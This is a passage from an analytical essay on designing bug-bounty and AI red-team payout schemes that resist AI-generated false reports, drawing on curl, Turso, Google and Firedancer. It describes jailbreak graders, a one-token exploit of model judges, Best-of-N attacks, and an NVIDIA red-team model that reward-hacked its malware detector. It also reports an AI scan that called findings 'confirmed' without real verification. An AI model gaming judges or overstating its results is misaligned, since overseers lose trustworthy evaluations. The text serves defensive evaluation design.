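The results after the bounty closed are also hard to interpret. Reports dropped substantially within weeks, but curl had moved to a different reporting site at the same time. In March it returned to the old site, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that invented reports were no longer a problem. The confirmed share had returned to 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. When someone asked what the project had done differently, the social media account bagder, evidently Stenberg's, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

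The quality of reports fell while curl was paying and recovered while it wasn't, but better AI models probably account for much of the recovery, so the case is weak evidence that ending a bounty improves reports. It is much stronger evidence that accurate reports can also overwhelm a small team. By the middle of 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the project closed its reporting form for all of July so that the maintainers could rest.

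### A minute to write, hours to check

Turso, which is rewriting the SQLite database, had a stricter bounty. It paid $1,000 for any bug that could corrupt data, and the tester had to extend Turso's own simulator to demonstrate it. Five people earned rewards, and bad submissions were rare. Then the company received so many AI-generated claims that its maintainers spent days doing little except closing them. Turso announced on 12 May 2026 that it was ending the programme, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry*.

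Costa, in *The Wonders of AI*, attributes the problem to the fact that a false submission takes perhaps a minute to generate, while the maintainers need hours to read it, understand it and respond.

Suppose the minute costs the sender 50 cents, and a check takes three hours at $100 an hour. At $1,000 per accepted report, the sender breaks even if one false report in 2,000 is accepted. Those 2,000 reports cost the sender $1,000 to send and the company $600,000 to check. Careful reviewers can't fix this by themselves, since few people could keep their error rate below one in 2,000 while reading that much.

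Unsupported reports keep taking up maintainers' time after the first reply. When Turso's maintainers rejected a submission, the sender or their bot often argued at length. The company then began closing suspected bot submissions automatically, and the bots asked for manual reviews. Other submissions came back almost unchanged from a different account.

A sponsor can use deposits and similar measures to discourage unsupported reports, and it can also reduce the work of reviewing them. Stenberg says that bad code contributions cause curl much less trouble than bad security reports, because about 200 automatic checks run on each contribution and nobody has to look at one that fails. A sponsor can screen findings the same way if they are submitted in a form that a machine can run. It should also refuse to discuss a claim at length until it has a reproducer, since a conversation with a language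 model can go on for as long as the maintainers keep answering.

### Why fluent text misleads people

Before language models, a long and precise report took hours to write, so its length and precision were reasonable signs that somebody had investigated. They no longer are, but readers still react to them. A longer story usually sounds more convincing, but it is if anything less likely to be true, because each added detail could be false.

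A false claim is also harder to refute than to make. "There is a memory error in this file" is one sentence, but a maintainer has to read the file to be sure it's wrong. A claim that looks specific is even harder to refute, because a maintainer who can't find the error may assume they missed it. Stenberg concludes that the better a worthless report looks, the more time maintainers waste on it.

Rejecting reports that sound like AI would no longer help, because the same models write both good and bad reports. Honest reporters use language models to translate or tidy their English. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and that most of their claims were accurate.

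### Why it misleads model judges

A sponsor might use a language model instead of a person to read the reports. This cuts the cost of checking, but the model gets the same text and may be misled by the same things.

AI safety researchers ran into this problem when studying jailbreaks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues argued that earlier studies had exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, because a model can agree to a forbidden request and then write something useless. Their automatic grader gives refusals no credit and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. They also found jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse.

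This was a clear improvement on counting non-refusals, but a chatbot could still score well by giving confident, detailed instructions for a reaction that doesn't work. A reproducer doesn't solve this, since a jailbreak may reliably produce the same useless answer.

Later work showed that model judges can accept text with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare an answer with the correct one. These judges often accepted a single colon, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The 274 false successes at the Commonwealth Bank were a milder case of the same mistake.

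Models also misjudge findings in ordinary software. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts published around it describe a May 2026 scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one. Of the other four, three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. According to its own notes, the scan had "confirmed" each finding only by inspecting the source code again.

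A later scan with another Anthropic tool did somewhat better. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project accepted five of the scan's 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the suggested fix for the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove.

Most of these findings described something real, but the tool overstated how serious it was. The maintainers who judged the findings also have a reason to reject them, since every confirmed vulnerability means more work. Stenberg says he intends to reject more of those that wouldn't hurt any users. In a payout scheme, the sponsor has a financial reason to reject findings.

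The safest response is to judge a result that can be checked, rather than the tester's written account. If a tester claims that an agent can be tricked into paying a stranger, the scorer can check the account balance. For a chatbot, the sponsor can put a harmless codeword behind the safeguards and pay a tester who extracts it. An ordinary program can verify the codeword. This method works less well as a test of dangerous knowledge, because the safeguards may protect a codeword better or worse than a recipe for a poison.

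### Google asks for less writing

In spring 2026, Google began asking for shorter reports of flaws in its Chrome browser, reasoning that AI has made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools can now explain bugs. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* quotes Google as saying that the best reports contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts" for validating the issue and sending it to the right team. The basic reward for a memory error is now $500, and Google pays more for reports showing that an attacker could reach and exploit it.

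Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, in a version last updated in December 2024, limits rewards to the first *actionable* report of a flaw, meaning the first with enough evidence to validate it. Without this rule, a tester could submit dozens of vague guesses and claim priority when somebody else proved one of them. The page also says that reports of merely theoretical bugs may earn less or nothing.

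Google's bounty for its open-source software offered rewards of $100 to $31,337, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that in March the team complained that many AI-generated reports contained invented accounts of how to trigger a flaw. The team began to require stronger proof for some classes of report.

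On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of flaws in its open-source products because of "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause doesn't affect earlier submissions. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the full announcement, which also exempts reports about the supply chain (the systems used to build and distribute the software). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

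The pause suggests that the stricter proof rule wasn't enough, but it doesn't show why. Google published no figures, and the rule covered only part of the programme. "Automated" submissions could also include working reproducers for harmless crashes, which would be invalid because of the lack of harm rather than a lack of proof.

### What a reproducer proves

A good reproducer can save a lot of time. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious memory error in curl and included a package that recreated the whole attack. Stenberg calls the report and the reproducer "awesome", and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. He also points out that maintainers need a reproducer anyway, to understand a fault and to test the repair. If the tester doesn't supply one, the maintainers have to build it themselves.

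A reproducer that took ten seconds to write is still good evidence if it makes the van hit the pedestrian on the company's own machine. One objection to requiring reproducers is that they are now easy to make. Stenberg says that making one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". A reproducer is therefore a poor sign of effort, but the sponsor isn't paying for effort. That ease also weakens the complaint that the requirement shuts out testers with little programming experience.

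A more serious problem is that a reproducer can cause the failure it is meant to demonstrate. One submission to Turso wrote random bytes into a database file and then reported that the file was corrupt. Another changed Turso's source code to make it damage the database. Anyone could reproduce these failures, but they didn't show a fault in Turso.

The company can prevent this, as it can prevent tampering with the scorer, by running only the tester's parameters on its own clean copies. Asking testers to explain briefly how the failure could arise without their help would also expose many fakes. Turso's maintainers, for example, could presumably have asked how random bytes would get into the file in normal use.

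Even a genuine reproducer shows only that a behaviour occurs, and the behaviour may not be a fault. Three of the five Mythos findings were documented behaviour, which anyone could have reproduced. Stenberg also describes a stream of reports in which AI models combine curl's options in ways real users are unlikely to try. The sponsor still has to apply its other rules to a reproduced failure, and a second simulator can help it check whether the failure would happen on a real street.

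### Failures that no one can replay on demand

A strict rule that every report must include a reproducible failure would exclude some of the most important findings. Some failures are too rare to appear in a few reruns, some are too dangerous to demonstrate, and some design flaws don't show up in any simulation. Each of these cases needs a different substitute for a reproducible failure.

#### Measuring a failure rate

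If a failure is rare, the tester can claim a rate. Suppose the tester claims that the van hits a pedestrian in one run in 50 of a certain scenario, and suppose the simulator reports a false collision in one run in 500. The company runs the scenario 500 times with its own random seeds. It should see about ten collisions if the claim is true and about one if the van never hits anyone. If it pays only when it sees five or more, it will accept a true claim about 97% of the time and a false one about 0.4% of the time.

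OpenAI requires certain attacks on agents to work at least half the time, which would rule out a failure that occurs in one conversation in 50. This limits the work of checking reports, but an agent with that failure rate would fail about 20,000 times in a million conversations.

Rarer failures take more runs to reproduce. The company needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the failure rate. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, that is three million runs, or more than 28 years of computing at five minutes per run.

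For failures that rare, the tester can force the unusual event that causes them. If the van fails when its main sensor drops out for half a second at the wrong moment, the tester can make it drop out then in every run. The company then checks that the van hits the pedestrian with the dropout and stops without it. It can estimate how often dropouts happen from its vans' driving records.

Google's rules for Chrome similarly let a tester alter the browser so that a timing-dependent bug appears reliably, as long as the report explains the change. Unlike in the fake Turso reports, the forced event also occurs when no tester is involved. A claim based on forcing a sensor to drop out would be weak if that sensor had never dropped out in a million hours of driving.

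#### Watching the test

If a demonstration is dangerous, the sponsor can arrange a *witnessed test*, in which the tester supplies the inputs and somebody the sponsor trusts runs the system and records what happens. The van could be tested on a closed track with a foam dummy. For a chatbot that might explain how to make a nerve agent, a chemist at an isolated computer could read the answer and report only whether it would help a poisoner, so the tester never needs to keep or send the dangerous text.

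The witness must control the equipment. A tester who brings his own laptop could show a recorded answer, and one who prepares the van could disable a sensor. The two sides should also agree in advance on the number of attempts, because an attack that works once in a hundred tries will look reliable if the witness sees only the successful try. The witness also needs to know the subject, or a confident but useless answer may pass as a dangerous one.

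A witnessed test takes specialists hours or days, so a sponsor can run one only for a few severe claims. The sponsor could first ask for a safe version of the attack, such as one that extracts a codeword, and bring in a chemist or other specialist only if that version succeeds.

#### A separate track for arguments

Suppose a tester notices in the van's wiring diagram that the main brake computer and its backup draw power from the same cable, so both will fail if the cable does. The simulator doesn't model cables, so no scenario can produce this failure, but the report may be more useful than any number of simulated collisions in fog.

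Such a report has to be narrative-only, and sponsors need a way to accept it without also accepting every other unsupported story. The company could ask for a list of premises, each with the page of the document that supports it. Here the premises are that the first computer uses the cable, that the second one does too, and that there is no other source of power. An engineer with the diagram can check them in minutes. The company can immediately reject a report that cites a page that doesn't exist.

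The report should also start with a short explanation in the tester's own words. Stenberg recommends this for all vulnerability reports, because a person who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it yet. Where possible, the tester should then predict a result that someone else can check. In this case, unplugging the cable in a workshop should stop both computers. If a mechanic tries this and both stop, the mechanic has reproduced the failure.

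Some arguments are harder to test, and people will disagree about them. From 26 October 2026, curl handles its less serious vulnerability reports in public. Anyone can comment on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is, and the maintainers will reconsider if someone gives them a convincing reason. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work among more people, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. He also accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, which is why the most serious reports stay private. A van company could divide its reports the same way and send arguments about deadly faults to a small panel bound to confidentiality.

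A failure that the company has measured or witnessed should earn the full payment. An argument should earn less until somebody confirms it, or the track for arguments would become the easiest place to send invented reports. But the tester shouldn't have to finish a demonstration before reporting a problem. Google lets Chrome researchers report a bug first and submit a working attack later, usually within six weeks, so that repairs can start early. The van company could likewise pay a small sum when an engineer has checked the wiring diagram, and the rest when the mechanic has pulled the plug.

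## Combining the checks, and how red teams adapt to them

Every check misses some invalid findings, so a sponsor needs several. The order of the checks largely determines their total cost, because a program can confirm for a fraction of a cent that a submission includes a random seed, while an afternoon of an engineer's time costs hundreds of dollars.

### The order of the checks

Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share r of submissions, while check B costs b and rejects a share s, whatever the other check decides. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per submission, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. A should go first if it costs less per rejection, that is, if a/r is less than b/s.

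With invented but plausible figures, 1,000 submissions to the van company would go through the checks like this:

| Check | Cost each | Share rejected | Submissions reaching it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files | $0.01 | 30% | 1,000 | $10 |
| Replay | $1 | 40% | 700 | $700 |
| Rules of access | $1 | 25% | 420 | $420 |
| Feasibility | $10 | 40% | 315 | $3,150 |
| Simulator fidelity | $20 | 33% | 189 | $3,780 |
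| Duplication | $50 | 50% | 126 | $6,300 |
| Human review | $300 | – | 63 | $18,900 |

The total is about $33,000, whereas having an engineer review all 1,000 submissions would cost $300,000.

Some checks also depend on the results of others. A program can and should compare the friction value with the permitted limits before running anything. But when the system under test is an AI agent, the company often needs a record of the run to see whether the attack touched something forbidden, so it can check most of the access rules only after the replay.

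The check for duplicates comes late because a finding should count as a duplicate only if it repeats a valid one. Otherwise, a vague guess could keep the tester who later proved it from being paid. Google's rule about actionable reports also prevents this. The company can still discard exact copies of an earlier file immediately.

The check for complete files works only if the form asks for the right things. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Longer forms make reports faster to sort but discourage people from sending them. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had reached it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The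 form that Longpre and colleagues built requires 6 fields, offers up to 30, and hides questions that don't apply. They had not yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up sorting.

It makes sense for a payout scheme to require only the details that later checks need, such as the parameters, seed and software version. A language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as six, so extra required questions would mostly take up honest testers' time.

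### The base-rate problem

Suppose 1,000 findings arrive and 5% of them are valid, which is slightly better than curl's rate in 2025. The company uses a check that correctly classifies 95% of valid findings and 95% of invalid ones. On average, the company accepts 47.5 of the 50 valid findings and 47.5 of the 950 invalid ones. At $1,000 per finding, it pays $95,000, half of it for invalid findings.

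A second check with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the findings that passed the first check, it accepts 95% of the valid ones, or 45.1, and 5% of the invalid ones, or 2.4, so about 95% of the findings that pass both checks are valid. Each check multiplies the odds that a finding is valid by 95/5 = 19, so the odds go from 1:19 to 1:1 and then to 19:1. But across both checks, the company also rejects about five of the 50 valid findings.

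The calculation depends on independence. The second check could be right on 95% of all findings and still make many of the same mistakes as the first. What matters is how many of the invalid findings that got past the first check also get past the second:

| Share of the first check's false acceptances that the second repeats | Valid findings accepted | Invalid findings accepted | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
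| 5% (independent) | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95% |
| 20% | 45.1 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50% | 45.1 | 23.8 | 66% |
| 100% | 45.1 | 47.5 | 49% |

In the last row, adding the second check makes the results slightly worse, because it rejects a few valid findings and no invalid ones. Yet all four versions of the check would look equally accurate if the company tested each on its own.

Language models that judge other models' answers seem to have this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers attacked four open models and ran the answers through a version of the StrongREJECT grader. People then labelled the answers that the grader had called harmful. On average, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip at telling which of these answers were actually harmful. The researchers' first experiment used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the same mix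 the van company has after one check. A second check of that quality would leave the mix almost unchanged.

This is indirect evidence of shared blind spots, because an average accuracy doesn't show how often two judges were wrong about the same answer. The labellers also counted instructions that wouldn't have worked as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so a sponsor with a stricter definition would get different numbers. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a second language model reading the same text. A check that uses different evidence, such as the balance of a test account or a braking test on a closed track, is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

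### Patterns across submissions

Some signs of gaming appear only when the company looks at many submissions together. All of them have innocent explanations too.

| Pattern | Possible gaming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company rejects nearly everything a tester sends | random or invented findings | the tester is a beginner, or an expert who works on difficult, uncertain cases |
| A tester's parameters cluster tightly | one fault resubmitted many times | the tester is mapping how far the fault extends, or uses a search program that has settled on one area |
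| The failures occur in only one version of the simulator | a bug in that version | the company repaired the van's software in the same release, or the tester has only that version |
| The same sentences appear in many reports | bulk generation, or one person with several accounts | the testers used the same template, translation tool or language model |

A low acceptance rate means little until a tester has submitted a lot. If each finding from an honest tester has a 5% chance of being accepted, 36% of honest testers will have none accepted after 20 submissions. After 100 submissions, only 0.6% will have none accepted, but that is still about six people in a crowd of 1,000.

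The company can investigate the other patterns more directly. If failures stop with a new simulator release, it can run the same van software in the old and new versions. If the failures occur only in the old version, the simulator change made them stop. That usually points to a bug in the old version, though the new version may have a bug that hides a real fault. For recycled text, a shared error is better evidence than a shared phrase. If five accounts all name the same nonexistent function, their reports probably have a common source, but that source could be a language model that five strangers asked the same question.

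Base rates are a problem here as well. Suppose 2% of 1,000 testers cheat, and a pattern appears in the submissions of 80% of the cheats and 5% of the honest testers. If the company flagged everyone whose submissions showed the pattern, it would flag 16 cheats and 49 honest testers. It should therefore use such patterns to decide which findings to examine more closely, and still pay for any that prove valid.

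### Testing the checks with planted findings

The company can measure how accurate its checks are by planting findings that it already knows to be valid or invalid. For valid ones, its engineers can submit collisions caused by faults they have since repaired, using the old software and first removing those faults from the list of known duplicates. For invalid ones, they can submit the pedestrian five metres ahead, the motorbike that passes through a barrier and a collision backed by an invented log. The reviewers shouldn't know which findings are planted.

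The company needs to plant both valid and invalid findings, since a check that rejected everything would be right about every invalid one. It also needs to plant more than one might expect. If the check accepts 3 of 100 planted invalid findings, the true rate at which it accepts invalid findings could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. If 5% of real submissions are valid and the check accepts 95% of those, the valid share of accepted findings would be 83% at the 1% rate and 38% at the 8% rate.

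To measure shared blind spots, the company should send each planted finding through every check, even after one has rejected it. It can then count how often two checks fail on the same finding.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces JudgeStressTest, a collection of cases on which judges are known to fail. It helps find a judge's weaknesses, but it would overstate the judge's error rate on ordinary submissions. The researchers also tested the contractors who labelled answers, requiring them to pass a quiz of ten examples with known answers before starting. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. A quiz at the start can't detect a reviewer who becomes tired or careless later, so a sponsor should keep mixing planted findings into the reviewers' work.

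Planted findings cover only the kinds of fault and trick that the company has thought of, so it should also review a random sample of real submissions, including rejected ones. The labellers in the audit saw only answers that the first judge had called harmful, because checking the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. This is a sensible way to look for false successes, but it can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. The equivalent mistake in a payout scheme is rejecting valid findings, which leaves honest testers unpaid.

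### A lottery for full reproduction

The company can replay every finding in its simulator, but it can't afford to take them all to a closed track. It could instead test a random sample there. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes something similar for research papers. An outside team would try to reproduce or refute a preset fraction of the most consequential safety claims, chosen by lottery. A laboratory couldn't avoid this by presenting its strongest claims as minor ones. Journals and funders would also randomly check the files behind papers and projects they had already accepted.

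The same proposal would require every red-team report to describe the assumed attacker, the limits on the attack and what counts as success, and to include a public summary, even if the full record stayed confidential. Before running anything, a van company could use these fields to see which rules a finding should satisfy.

Navaie presents this as an untested proposal and concedes that organisations with enough money could still produce convincing but empty paperwork. Some evidence suggests that independent checks are rare when they aren't required. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim, but the sample was small and only one person assessed it.

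Whether a lottery deters fabrication depends mostly on how much a tester loses when caught. Suppose a company pays $1,000 per finding and sends a random 10% of accepted findings to the track before paying. A tester disguises simulator exploits well enough to pass the ordinary checks, but track tests always expose them. If the tester loses only the payment for the exposed finding, each fake still earns $900 on average. For fakes to earn nothing on average, the tester would also have to lose $9,000 each time one was exposed.

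Much of that loss can come from the tester's other findings. Suppose the company holds all payments until the draw and cancels all of a tester's pending payments if one finding turns out to be fabricated. A tester with n fakes avoids detection with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the expected income is $1,000 × n × 0.9ⁿ. This peaks at about $3,500 with nine or ten fakes and falls to about $260 with 50. Without the cancellation rule, 50 fakes would earn $45,000. The rule limits the profit from cheating but doesn't eliminate it, and it works only if testers can't spread their fakes over several accounts.

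Honest testers also need protection, because the real failures they report don't always recur on the track. The company should therefore cancel a tester's other payments only when it has evidence that the tester knew the finding was false. It should draw the findings for track testing after they arrive, using a method that outsiders can verify, so that it can't send embarrassing findings to the track more often than others.

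### Learning the checks' mistakes

A check's measured error rate holds only while testers keep submitting the same kinds of finding. A red team that sees the verdicts can learn which invalid findings get through and send more of them. Suppose testers discover one kind that the check always accepts, and 200 of the next 950 invalid findings are of that kind. On average, the check then accepts 237.5 invalid findings (all 200 of that kind and 5% of the other 750) and 47.5 valid ones. The valid share of accepted findings falls from 50% to 17%.

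Human testers may need months to discover such a weakness, but an AI red team could find it sooner because it gets thousands of verdicts during training. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier attackers that overfitted to their reward, which made their attacks less varied.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published by NVIDIA researchers in April 2026, describes an attacker that gamed its reward in early experiments. The attacker had to make a target model write malware, but its reward came from a detector that only checked whether the reply contained code. It learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which usually produced code and earned the reward even if the code was harmless. Other attackers copied the example given in their instructions.

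In the later experiments, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each of the attacker's goals, and a judge model used them to decide whether an attack had worked. These experiments produced no significant reward hacking.

The difference is only weak evidence for using varied judgements. The researchers describe examples without counting how often hacking occurred in either set-up. They also changed several things at once, including the number of goals and the attacker's instructions, so the improvement may not have come from the varied judgements. Each run used a single judge model with different questions for different goals, so they didn't test a panel of judges. The only attacker they trained was a small model, Qwen3-8B.

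The study also shows how a sponsor might use a check that the attacker never trains on. On its training goals, scored using the judges' questions, the best attacker's success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% afterward. On new goals, scored by detectors that hadn't supplied its rewards, the rate rose from 21% to 29%. Some of the larger gain may have come from learning to satisfy the judges, but the attacker may also just have been worse at the new goals. Scoring the same attacks with both methods would be a cleaner test. A separate check also loses its value if the sponsor repeatedly uses it to choose between attackers, because this favors attackers that exploit its mistakes.

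An attacker can exploit a check without learning anything. The *Best-of-N* attack randomly changes the characters of a request, tries up to 10,000 versions and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. With that many tries, the judge will probably rate some harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a disproportionate share of such attacks' apparent success comes from the judge's mistakes, although nobody designed the attacks to exploit them.

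The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of apparent successes that are real. If a judge reports a rate of 80% and half of the apparent successes are false, the corrected rate is 40%. The corrected rate gives a sponsor a better estimate of how vulnerable the system is, but it doesn't show which individual findings to pay for.

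The van company can slow this learning by sending verdicts in weekly batches and by regularly adding new planted findings that resemble recent accepted ones. If the red team is an AI, the company can have people review a sample of the highest-scoring attacks and correct the scorer before training continues.

### Collusion

A tester can also cheat with the help of someone who runs a check. If the person operating the reference solver learns of a scenario in advance, they can practise it until the solver avoids a collision that no unprepared driver would avoid. A reviewer can approve invalid findings for a share of the payout, or tell a friend about an honest tester's finding so that the friend can submit it first.

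The simplest defence is to assign reviewers and solver operators at random after a finding arrives, and to hide the tester's name from them. If one of the company's 20 reviewers takes bribes, a tester has a 5% chance of getting that reviewer. If two reviewers must approve each finding, that chance rises to 10%, but the tester still has to fool the other reviewer. The company should also pay reviewers the same amount whatever they decide, and record the time of each submission before anyone reads it.

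Planted findings expose reviewers who approve everything, but not a reviewer who favours one friend, because the planted findings don't come from that friend. To check for favouritism, the company can have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of findings and see whether the first was more lenient with one tester than with others. If so, the reviewer and that tester may still just honestly agree about which failures matter, so the company would have to look at the findings themselves.

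If AI reviewers are copies of the same model as the red team, both may favour the same kinds of argument, even without exchanging messages. As with simulated customers, using models from different developers only partly reduces this risk.

The sponsor also has a financial interest in the verdicts. If it runs the reference solver itself, it can avoid payouts by giving the solver too little time, so that solvable scenarios look impossible. Testers should therefore be able to see the solver's recorded runs and ask an outsider to repeat them.

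### Secret checks and fair rules

Publishing every detail of the checks would help cheats prepare submissions that pass them. But keeping all the details secret would make honest testers waste weeks on findings the company won't accept, and would let the company invent a reason to avoid paying for an expensive one.

Fixed limits can't stay secret for long. Suppose the company secretly rejects scenarios with visibility below some limit between 0 and 128 metres. A tester who changes only the visibility can try 64 metres, then 32 or 96 depending on the verdict, and find the limit to within a metre in seven submissions. Secrecy would delay a determined cheat by a week or so, but an honest tester might never learn why the company kept rejecting their foggy scenarios.

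Random choices are different, because knowing the last one doesn't help a tester predict the next. The company can therefore publish the definition of a valid finding, the permitted limits and the failure criterion, while keeping secret the replay seeds, the planted findings and the next lottery draw. OpenAI explains in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that the model's training environments similarly fix what the attacker controls and what counts as success.

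The company can also show that it didn't change its secret material during the audit. Navaie proposes that researchers publish *hashes* of their files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. The company could publish hashes of its planted findings and replay seeds before the audit opens, then release the files when it ends so that testers can check them against the hashes.

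Testers will still need a way to challenge a rejection that rests on secret evidence. An outside reviewer could examine that evidence and tell the tester which requirement the finding failed, without revealing how the check works. The reviewer should be bound to confidentiality and paid the same whatever the result. The company should publish how often the reviewer overturns each kind of rejection. If half the appeals over feasibility succeed, for example, the company's reference solver is probably too weak.

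## Deposits, limits, reputation and pay for audits that find nothing

A sponsor can reject a bad finding only after it arrives, and has to pay for the checking. The sponsor can also set terms under which testers lose money for submitting bad findings and honest testers earn something even when they find nothing.

### When a submission pays

Suppose the van company pays P for an accepted finding and asks for a deposit d with each submission. It returns the deposit if it accepts the finding and keeps it otherwise. Preparing the submission costs c, and the company accepts it with probability p. On average, the tester earns

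pP − (1 − p)d − c,

which is positive when

p > (c + d)/(P + d).

If the payout P is $10,000 and the cost c of submitting a report is $1, a submitter without a deposit breaks even when the chance of acceptance is 1/10,000, or 0.01%. A $500 deposit, lost if the report is rejected, raises that threshold to 501/10,500, or about 4.8%. If one in 2,000 invented reports is accepted, the sender makes an average of $4 per report without the deposit and loses about $496 with it.

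A deposit also affects who checks a doubtful finding. Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags modelled this for bug bounties in 2016. A tester can check a suspected flaw before reporting it or leave that to the sponsor, and the programme's rules determine which pays better. Suppose a tester thinks a suspected flaw has a 10% chance of being real and could check it with $200 of work. Without a deposit, sending it unchecked earns $999 on average and checking first earns about $800. With a $500 deposit, sending it unchecked earns only $549 on average, so the tester checks first.

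The company should set the deposit just high enough to discourage reports that aren't worth reviewing. Suppose it gains $90,000 from learning of a fault, after paying the reward, and a review costs $300. It then benefits from reading any report with a better than 1 in 300 chance of being valid, and a deposit of about $32 is enough to discourage weaker ones. A $500 deposit would also discourage reports with a 2% or 4% chance of being valid, which are worth reading. A larger deposit makes sense when reports arrive faster than reviewers can read them, because each report then delays the rest.

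In the AI Cyber Challenge, the penalty for wrongly linked findings worked like a deposit in points. It equaled the reward for a correct link, so when the full points were at stake, a link was worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong. The competition also credited a vulnerability only if a competing program supplied an input that triggered it, and it scaled down the scores of programs that made many inaccurate submissions.

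A sponsor can train an AI red team in the same way. With a reward of 1 for a valid finding and −0.05 for an invalid one, the threshold for submitting is again about a 4.8% chance that the finding is valid. But the red team must be able to submit nothing and receive 0. If it has to submit something every round, as in Christiano's game, it can't hold back a weak finding.

All these thresholds depend on testers knowing their odds. Someone who believes a chatbot has found a fatal flaw will pay the deposit, and may need to lose it two or three times before learning to check the chatbot's findings.

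### What honest testers lose

Take a tester who considers spending $8,000 worth of time on a difficult fault. If the company wrongly rejects a share w of valid findings, the tester can expect to earn

(1 − w) × $10,000 − w × $500 − $8,001.

The work pays only if w is below about 19%, compared with 20% without the deposit. The deposit makes little difference to this tester because the main loss from a wrongful rejection is the $10,000. A company that wants people to work on hard problems should worry more about its reviewers' mistakes than about the size of the deposit.

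The deposit matters much more to people without savings. A student who is 90% sure of a finding would gain about $8,950 on average by submitting it, but can't submit it without $500 in cash. Even a student who has the $500 may not want to take a one-in-ten chance of losing it and missing the rent. A professional with ten reports under review would have $5,000 held in deposits, perhaps for months.

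The company could waive the deposit on a first report, or deduct it from later earnings. But then it has to stop people from sending several "first" reports under different names.

A non-refundable fee costs honest testers more than a deposit that deters spam equally well. To reach the 4.8% threshold with a fee alone, the company would have to charge about $476. The student would pay all of it, whereas the deposit costs the student $50 on average.

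### Charges for each report

Some programmes nevertheless charge fees. Firedancer, developed by the American company Jump Crypto, is software that checks transactions on the Solana blockchain. According to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*, a month-long contest to find flaws in it in spring 2026 drew 809 reports from 162 people. The reports contained only 127 distinct findings, and the backlog at one point reached 299 reports.

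In October, the Firedancer team began requiring testers to *burn*, or permanently destroy, one SOL for each report they want considered for a reward. SOL is Solana's currency, and one SOL was then worth about $100. The tester doesn't get it back even if the report is a duplicate (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*).

That is a real risk for honest testers, because nearly half of the valid reports in the contest were duplicates. If a valid report has an even chance of being new, a tester with a $2,000 finding still earns $900 on average after the fee. But even a careful tester can't know whether someone else has already reported the same finding. Immunefi, a platform that hosts bounties for blockchain projects, has introduced a tool that flags duplicates before submission, according to Ng. It would remove most of this risk, although spammers could use it too.

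Jump Crypto doubled its rewards until 20 November, to between $2,000 and $200,000. With a $100 fee and $1 in preparation costs, a submission aimed at the smallest reward is profitable on average if its chance of acceptance is above about 5%. For the largest reward, the threshold is about 0.05%. A flat fee therefore does little to deter people who invent critical flaws, and those reports take the longest to check. A fee that rose with the claimed severity would deter them better.

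The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, also makes testers burn some of the blockchain's currency before they can submit a report, and gives no refunds. It describes the burn as small and as a measure against spam. Reports must include a working demonstration of the flaw, and the foundation doesn't reply to those that lack one or fall outside the programme's scope. A tester who misread the rules could therefore lose the fee without learning why.

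A sponsor that keeps forfeited deposits gains $500 each time it rejects a report, which gives it an extra reason to reject findings. Burning the money removes that incentive. If the van company prefers refundable deposits, it could instead give the forfeited ones to a charity or a road-safety fund.

### Identity and reputation

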